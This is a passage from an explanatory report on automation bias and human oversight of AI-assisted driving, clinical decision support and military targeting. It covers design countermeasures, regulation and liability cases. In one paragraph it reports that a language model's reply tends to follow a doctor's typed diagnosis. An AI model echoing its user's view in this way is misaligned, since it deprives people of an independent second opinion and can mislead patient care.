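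Putting his name on the approval doesn't necessarily make the officer responsible in the sense Sparrow and Ramos mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says meaningful control requires, among other things, that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. An officer who can't see the evidence, or has no time to examine it, doesn't meet that requirement. Defenders of human control can answer that the solution is to give him more time and information, not to let the software decide. If his superiors refuse him both, they have more influence than he does over who dies, and they are more to blame.

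## Which design and training measures improve acceptance decisions?

More time and information would make an officer's veto more useful. Designers and organisations can also try to keep operators attentive, change the order in which they see the evidence, or train them differently. But a measure that only makes operators more suspicious will also lead them to reject more of the AI's correct recommendations. An experiment that reports only a fall in over-reliance therefore omits how often people rejected correct recommendations.

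### Keeping the driver's eyes on the road

Cars with partial automation monitor drivers with a cabin camera, a steering-wheel sensor or both, and give escalating warnings when a driver's attention lapses. Designers hope the warnings will bring drivers' attention back and teach them not to let it wander again.

Drivers can also learn how quickly they need to respond to reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that, in the trial with 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean that they had become more attentive.

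The car in that trial had only a steering-wheel sensor. About half of its warnings went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough, so even careful drivers learned to nudge the wheel. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, in which the car stopped and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, so even the harshest penalty evidently did little to deter that person.

IIHS also lent a Volvo to 29 people for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with the automation on than when driving unaided. One group that drove after Volvo had updated its attention reminders was still distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. The effect of the update is unclear because IIHS had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways.

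In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated one of 14 systems acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. In the tests, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or hold a foam block the size of a phone. To meet the standard for reminders, a car has to alert an inattentive driver in two ways, such as by sound and on the screen, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it has to add a third kind of alert or begin slowing down. Lexus's Teammate, the highest-rated system, gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

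Even a car that meets this standard can travel more than 300 metres at 120 km/h before the first alert. In Mountain View, less than six seconds passed between Autopilot's mistake and the impact. Reminders can make long lapses rarer, but they will often come too late if the car makes a mistake just after the driver looks away.

A camera can't tell whether a driver who is watching the road is waiting for the car to brake, as some did on Victor and colleagues' test track. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rated Ford's BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E "good" for attention reminders and "acceptable" for driver monitoring. No other system scored higher for driver monitoring. According to the NTSB, the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia both involved 2022 Mach-Es in hands-free mode. These two crashes can't show that the monitoring was useless, because nobody knows how many crashes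 it prevented.

Carmakers could also let drivers steer a little within the lane without switching the automation off. Owners of cars that allow this are 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These figures rely on what owners say they would do, and different kinds of people may buy different cars. The design would also avoid the accidental shutdowns that NHTSA found in some Autopilot crashes.

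The ratings put limited pressure on manufacturers. In January 2026 they still covered only the original 14 systems, and they do not count towards IIHS's main awards. The Tesla Model Y won the highest of these awards in September, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), although both of the Tesla systems tested were rated poor. Those systems ran software from before the 2023 recall.

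### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who records her own diagnosis first has at least looked at the evidence and has something to compare with the AI's answer, but she may cling to her own diagnosis. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of 70 clinicians using a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and another gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with comments on each.

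In one trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first were slightly more accurate than those who saw it second, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the AI was usually right, any order that made clinicians more likely to follow it would tend to improve their accuracy. The trial therefore can't show which order better protects them when the AI is wrong.

Having the doctor diagnose first also has a drawback specific to language models. If she types in her diagnosis, the model's reply tends to follow it, as Lopez and colleagues found, so she loses an independent second opinion. Software could avoid this by generating the model's answer from the patient's record before receiving the doctor's, then showing the two together.

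In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think about AI advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to click to request it, and some had to wait for it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often in these conditions than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, though they still accepted some.

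Participants also disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Outside a laboratory, a hospital can buy a more pleasant product instead, and a doctor can get past a compulsory text box with a meaningless entry. The benefit was also smaller for people who do not enjoy demanding mental work, who may need the help most.

Forced reflection takes time even when the AI is right. Thirty seconds on each of 120 daily recommendations would take a doctor an hour. It makes more sense to require reflection only where a mistake would be serious and an independent judgement is possible. For instance, an analyst assessing a fixed military target could write down what a building appears to be before she sees its label in the database.

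### Showing confidence and reasons

An operator who knows how likely a particular recommendation is to be right can compare that probability with her threshold for accepting it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income exceeded $50,000. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final answers were no more accurate on average, apparently because they had little information that the model lacked, so doubting its answer didn't help them find a better one.

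Doctors often have other information, which may be why ratings of the advice's accuracy raised scores in Qazi and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT-5.1. But the ratings have to be right for the doctors' own patients. Suppose a doctor should accept a recommendation only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct, and the software displays 95%. If only 80% of the answers labelled 95% are correct at her hospital, the display will lead her to accept recommendations she should reject.

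A driver would need to understand a display of the car's confidence at a glance. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested such a display in a driving simulator, showing drivers how well the car could drive itself in snow. Drivers who had the display took over faster when they needed to, but spent less time looking at the road. They may have relied on the display instead of watching the road, which would be dangerous if it overstated the car's ability.

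Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The image-based explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, and sources that looked supportive made physicians more willing to follow CORA's mistakes. An explanation is more useful if it makes the advice easier to check, for example by pointing to a measurement that the doctor can quickly repeat.

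A system can also list what would change its recommendation. MedGPT Clinical Explorer, the lung cancer planner that Wang and colleagues tested, lists the treatment options, the facts each depends on, and what to do if those facts turn out otherwise. A doctor can act on this list even if she can't judge the recommendation. For a 68-year-old who needed constant oxygen and whose cancer seemed to have returned, the system ranked cautious radiotherapy first, but made it depend on a biopsy and tests of whether the lungs could tolerate treatment, with palliative care as the alternative.

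Much of the benefit in that experiment may have come from better references. When physicians could search the same knowledge base without the planner, they improved about three-fifths as much as they did with it. The experiment didn't test whether the conditions helped physicians notice a wrong plan.

### When the AI withholds its answer

Selective prediction means showing operators an AI's answer only when it seems likely to be right, so that doubtful answers can't mislead them. Developers have mostly evaluated the idea in simulations, which assume that when the AI withholds an answer, people decide as they would without an AI.

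In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have more than one of these. One group saw every score. For the other, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores, plus a few right ones to imitate an imperfect filter, with the message "the model defers to you".

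The table compares treatment decisions on the conditions whose scores the filter selected for hiding.

| | No AI | Doubtful scores shown | Doubtful scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians who saw the doubtful scores gave more unneeded treatment and missed more cases that needed treatment than clinicians with no AI. Hiding those scores removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but missed cases stayed about as common. A hospital that already uses such an AI would therefore probably do better to hide the doubtful scores. Whether a hospital should use the AI at all also depends on how much the other scores help, which these figures don't include.

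The estimates are imprecise, and Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group statistically with the cases without AI but didn't compare the two AI groups with each other. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later misses.

Every clinician in the group with hidden scores had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They also had to estimate the likelihood of all three conditions, so they were unlikely to have forgotten the hidden one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing. That would be a natural mistake, because silence from most warning systems means that all is well. Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A visible score for heart failure may have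 made pneumonia, whose score was hidden, seem less likely.

Reassurance may not be the only reason clinicians held back treatment. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred to them, so some may have held back because they felt less certain. If so, a clearer message about what the AI's silence means would not fully solve the problem.

The share of needed treatments that clinicians missed was two percentage points higher with AI than without it among those who had used decision-support software before, and 13 points higher among the rest. The experienced clinicians may have learned how to interpret a missing score, but they were also older and more often physicians, and this comparison was exploratory. Instead of relying on experience, a display could mark the condition as "not assessed" and state how common it is among similar patients, though the experiment did not test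 this.

### Meeting errors in training

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes has a limited effect. Some drivers who had watched videos about their car's limits still hit an obstacle, and physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors. Letting people experience failures may work better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but still incompletely.

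The effect may fade once the operator returns to a system that is nearly always right. To counter this, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could similarly plant mistakes in the AI's marks on scans. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and the AI makes a serious mistake on one in 1,000, she meets a real mistake about once in 20 working days. One planted mistake a day would give her 20 times as much practice. After 250 days, the hospital could estimate the share she catches to within about four percentage points if it was near 90%.

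Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot the fakes. The software must also remove them before they affect a patient. Because planted errors make the AI look less reliable than it is, the hospital should check whether radiologists have started rejecting more of its correct marks.

Practice without automation is meant to preserve the skill that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures without the usual automation. If the same holds elsewhere, operators need to practise working out what is happening more than the physical task.

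A doctor who practises by working without AI for a day may put patients at a disadvantage. In the MASAI trial, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If that difference applied to every radiologist, one who read 5,000 scans a year without AI would find about seven fewer cancers. Old scans with known outcomes would provide similar practice without affecting patients' care.

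Drills for air-defence crews should include false alarms where the correct response is to wait. A crew that trains only on real attacks learns that firing is always right, and never practises the decision the Patriot crew faced with the Tornado.

### Staff, time and second reviewers

Training can't help reviewers who have no time to apply it. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Two independent one-hour checks of each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 2,000 person-hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 people. A military can check fixed targets before a war begins, but not mobile launchers.

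A commander with fewer reviewers can either limit the number of nominations or accept that some will get little scrutiny. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

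A limit on how many recommendations one person handles per hour is easy to enforce, but it also delays urgent cases. A minimum time per case is weaker, because an officer can let the time pass without opening the images. An organisation would learn more by recording which evidence reviewers open, though reviewers may then click on images just to appear attentive, much as Tesla drivers nudged the wheel.

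Adding a second reviewer helps less if both people see the same AI output and each assumes that the other has checked it. In Skitka's study, pairs made as many errors as individuals. The second reviewer should work without knowing the first one's answer, and preferably from different evidence. Independent review roughly doubles the work, so it suits a minority of cases, such as the high-risk scans that two radiologists read in MASAI.

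### What changed in Maven after Minab

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and strengthened its rules for reviewing targets before a strike.

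The automatic flags address a weakness in the earlier procedure that Albergotti described, because a reviewer who saw nothing odd about the site in Minab would have had no reason to ask for a satellite image comparison. But Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so the same wrong label can reappear in the next target list unless an analyst updates the entry.

A second automated check may add little if it uses the same data as the first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have the wrong label and the first check catches 16 of them. If the second check also catches 80% of errors and fails for unrelated reasons, an average of 0.8 wrong labels will remain. But suppose both checks use the same data, as when a second AI model reads the same database entry, and three of the four remaining errors can't be detected from that data. The second check can then catch only the fourth, with an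 80% chance of doing so, and an average of 3.2 wrong labels will remain.

New satellite images and public maps are better for this purpose because they don't depend on the old label. Some targeting experts hope automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag sites for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In Minab, the school's website and the fence visible from above both contradicted the database. But public information also contains errors, and an enemy could add a false school to a map to protect a base.

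A second check can also make the first reviewer less careful. Suppose analysts working alone catch half of all wrong labels. If they keep checking as before and the software independently catches 40%, 30% of the errors will get through. If they stop checking sites without a flag, 60% will get through, compared with 50% before the upgrade. Like the clinicians whose AI deferred to them, analysts may take the absence of a flag as evidence, in their case that a site is safe to strike.

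Someone must also have the authority and time to respond to flags. Officials reportedly ignored the warnings that The New Arab described, and commanders could ignore flags too unless each one blocks a strike until a named person resolves it. The Pentagon hasn't published figures on how many flags Maven raises, how many are correct or how often commanders proceed anyway, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes work.

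### Matching the measure to the time available

An operator with only seconds to act can't reflect or consult anyone, so most protection has to come from earlier training or from a separate system that acts without her, such as emergency braking. With more time, she can rely more on independent judgement and evidence.

| Measure | Seconds (driver, air-defence crew) | Minutes (scan, moving target) | Days (treatment plan, fixed target) | Main side effect |
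|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention monitoring | Useful against long lapses | Little use | Little use | People learn to satisfy the monitor |
| Own judgement first | Too slow | Useful for serious cases | Useful | Delay; people cling to their first answer |
| Confidence display | Only if readable at a glance | Useful if accurate locally | Useful if accurate locally | People follow confident mistakes |
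| Explanations and stated conditions | Too slow | Only if quick to check | Useful | Wrong advice becomes more persuasive |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Risky without an explicit alert | Useful if the display marks the gap | Useful if someone must fill the gap | More missed cases than without AI |
| Practice with failures | In a simulator beforehand | Planted errors during routine work | Exercises with faulty intelligence | More rejection of right advice |
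| Second reviewer | Rarely possible | For high-risk cases | Useful with separate evidence | Each relies on the other |
| Second automated check | Useful if it can act alone | Useful if its data are independent | Useful if its data are independent | False flags; people trust unflagged cases |

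## What do law and liability demand of the operator?

Carmakers, hospitals and armed forces can ignore most of these measures unless the law requires them. Regulators set the requirements a system must meet before anyone may sell or use it, and if it causes harm, courts decide who pays or goes to prison. A court can hold an operator responsible even if they followed every rule for using the AI.

### When a driver may look away

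Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU, approve new car models under technical regulations from a United Nations forum in Geneva. Three of these regulations deal with automation.

| UN regulation | What it covers | What the driver must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171, driver control assistance | Level 2 | Watch the road at all times | In force since 2024 |
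| 157, automated lane keeping | Level 3 on motorways, up to 130 km/h | Stay available and take over when asked | In force since 2021 |
| 185, automated driving systems | Cars that do all the driving while the system is on | Depends on the design; some need a person to take over when asked | Approved by the forum in June 2026, not yet in force |

Under Regulation 171, a Level 2 car must check that the driver is watching the road. At ordinary speeds, it must warn her once she has looked away for about five seconds, then escalate the warnings and stop the car if she does not respond. The IIHS standard allows ten seconds before the first alert. Even five seconds is nearly as long as the car in Mountain View took to crash after steering off course.

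Regulation 157 lets the driver do other things while the car drives. She must stay belted in her seat, and the car must keep confirming that she is awake and able to take over. After a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. One review cited by Zhang and colleagues judged ten seconds adequate. During that time, the manufacturer's system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid.

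The newest rules put more of the burden on the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have a company-wide safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system is safe. It must also test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor it after sale.

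Countries have not finished adopting these rules. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text for countries that do not use the UN's approval system, such as the United States, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

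National traffic law, rather than the car's approval, determines who broke the law in a crash. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn away from the road while a Level 3 system drives. But they must take over without delay if the car signals them to, or if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving. A driver may therefore be at fault even without a signal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives drivers more protection. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company is responsible instead. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

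American federal law leaves the driver's duties to the states and lets manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA has no standard for how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver. It mostly acts after problems appear, by requiring companies to report serious crashes and by seeking recalls, as it did with Autopilot. Some states have reassigned the driver's duties for driverless cars. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law while the system is driving.

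China began tightening its rules after three students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car that had been using assisted driving shortly before it crashed. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The standard would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. That December the ministry approved two Level 3 models for limited use, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

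In all these places, a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly. Driver monitoring systems can enforce only part of that duty, because a driver can watch a hazard and still wait for the car to act.

### Whether a doctor can check the reasons

In the United States, an AI that advises doctors may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, or no approval at all. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

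- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA suggests that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. Advice for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it independently. The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly.

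Under these criteria, software that marks mammograms or bowel growths always counts as a medical device because it analyses images. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment also counts, because it is urgent. A language model that reads a patient's notes and proposes possible diagnoses could be exempt if it shows its reasons, even though its advice may cover a far wider range than that of the other systems.

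The FDA loosened the rules in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Its examples include several risk scores. A program that predicts heart attacks or strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but one that predicts whether they will happen in the next 24 hours cannot.

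Lawyers disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from an American law firm, says that software that gives a single recommendation can now be exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that it is still legally a device, which the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Their reading fits the text better, and under it the agency could reverse that choice without a new law. They also note that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

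Cooley criticises the FDA's concern with automation bias because the only evidence the guidance cites for it is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but two studies support the concern itself. Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study and physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study did much worse when the advice was wrong, even though neither group was under the kind of pressure that the FDA treats as most dangerous.

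A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns whether a doctor could check the advice, not whether she does so or gets it right. CORA listed its sources, much as the FDA recommends, yet physicians were more willing to accept its wrong answers when a source seemed to support them. A developer could therefore meet the criterion with a feature that makes errors more persuasive. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. Such a test would be more informative if it included wrong recommendations.

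The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on them (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts the devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the approach. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best able to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

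### A European law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

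Of the three sectors, only medicine will have to apply Article 14 directly. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Cars are on a separate list of products that already have their own safety laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products on that list, and Article 14 is not among them, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The EU must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, but carmakers need not follow them before then.

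Hospitals will also have to wait for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. The EU postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on the stand-alone list, so it may have to comply eight months before software that marks mammograms.

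The article may not apply in full to medical devices even then. The amendments let the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where other EU law gives equal or better protection, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide the details. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, so manufacturers can argue that a separate duty is unnecessary. That protection should count as equal only if it addresses the case of a doctor who understands the device well and still accepts its mistakes.

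The amendments also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations using AI previously had to make sure their staff understood it well enough. Cooley reports that the Commission and national governments must now "support and facilitate" such training instead.

Awareness is a modest goal. A hospital could comply with the wording of Article 14 by giving its doctors a course like the one in Qazi and colleagues' study, but that course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. The requirement for authority may matter more, because a radiologist who has to justify every disagreement with the AI to a manager is not really free to disagree.

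### Software that only recommends a strike

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last given a major revision in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt, so the review would not have covered Patriot in automatic mode.

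Maven does not fit this definition, because a person approves each strike. The directive also covers weapons that suggest targets to an operator, but it is unclear how far the rules apply to Maven, because it is a planning platform that serves many different weapons. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

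Rules that depend on who makes the final decision can treat very similar arrangements differently. Software that selects a target and fires is an autonomous weapon, but it is not if an officer approves the same target after three seconds, even though he may have contributed nothing to the decision. The same problem arose with the Patriot missile system, whose crews confirmed mistaken targets in semi-automatic mode.

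A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would narrow this gap by making the Pentagon extend its AI policy to software that influences planning, target development or recommendations to attack. The article argues that Congress should go further and require the military, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, to stop using a system in comparable missions until an independent review is complete. Opponents could object that this would remove a useful tool during a war, and that people working faster without it might make more mistakes. The requirement would also do nothing about an error until someone had died and the evidence had become public.

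International commitments address the problem more directly but are not binding. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, people who approve the use of military AI or operate it should understand a system well enough to make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration covers decision-support systems, so it applies to Maven, but it sets no minimum amount of training, no test and no penalty.

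The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that the May 2025 draft text from the convention's expert group included a duty to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. But the draft deals with autonomous weapons, so even a binding version might not cover Maven's nominations.

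A binding version is not close. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and midway through the week a campaign coalition counted 98 in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But all 128 parties to the convention had to agree. The talks failed on 21 November because of Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American opposition as well.

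The conference instead told the expert group to keep drafting until 2028 and to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any government that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again.

The existing laws of war cover targets recommended by AI. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so an officer with a month to examine a fixed building must check more thoroughly than one with a minute to identify a moving launcher. An officer who approves a target based only on the software's output could violate this duty if better evidence was easy to find.

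### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

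In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, McGee. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). So the driver's duty to supervise did not free Tesla from responsibility for a design that the jury thought contributed to the crash.

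In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company in a brief to the appeals court. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million Tesla owes in compensation, the punitive damages would fall to $129 million, and the total would fall from $243 million to $172 million.

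Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. One concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine in California. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Settlements compensate families but keep evidence about how drivers understood the system out of open court and leave few rulings for later judges to follow.

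European victims may soon find it easier to recover money from manufacturers. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. If a court found a car or a diagnostic program defective, the victim could therefore claim full compensation from its manufacturer, which would have to pursue the driver or doctor for their share.

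### How jurors judge doctors

A doctor is usually liable for malpractice if she harms a patient by giving care below the standard expected of a competent colleague. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gives an unusual treatment because the AI recommended it risks being sued if the treatment goes wrong, while one who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe even if the AI's recommendation was right.

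Experiments with ordinary people only partly support that prediction. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor chose a drug dose with advice from an AI and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors most favourably for following advice to give the standard dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice gained no comparable protection, so following an AI seemed to count in a doctor's favour in itself.

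In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI had found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

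The radiologist made the same mistake in both rows, but participants blamed her more when she had overruled a correct AI. They were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI raised false alarms. Without that figure, jurors see one correct warning and have no reason to think of the many false ones the radiologist rightly dismissed.

Both experiments used short written cases, and the participants decided alone, without lawyers or expert witnesses. Real juries might judge differently, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Neither experiment asked people to judge a radiologist who followed a false mark and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy, so the results show only part of the legal risk.

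### Commanders and honest mistakes

Command responsibility makes a military leader criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable if he had effective control over his forces, knew or should have known that they were committing crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes.

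The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI recommendations badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who approves a wrong target usually has not committed one either, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge and he sincerely believed that the target was military. The commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The law is clearest when a commander deliberately orders an unlawful attack, and weakest when he lets his staff approve target nominations too fast to check them. Some courts have treated recklessness as enough for certain crimes, which might cover a commander who knew that a target list contained many errors and used it without further checks.

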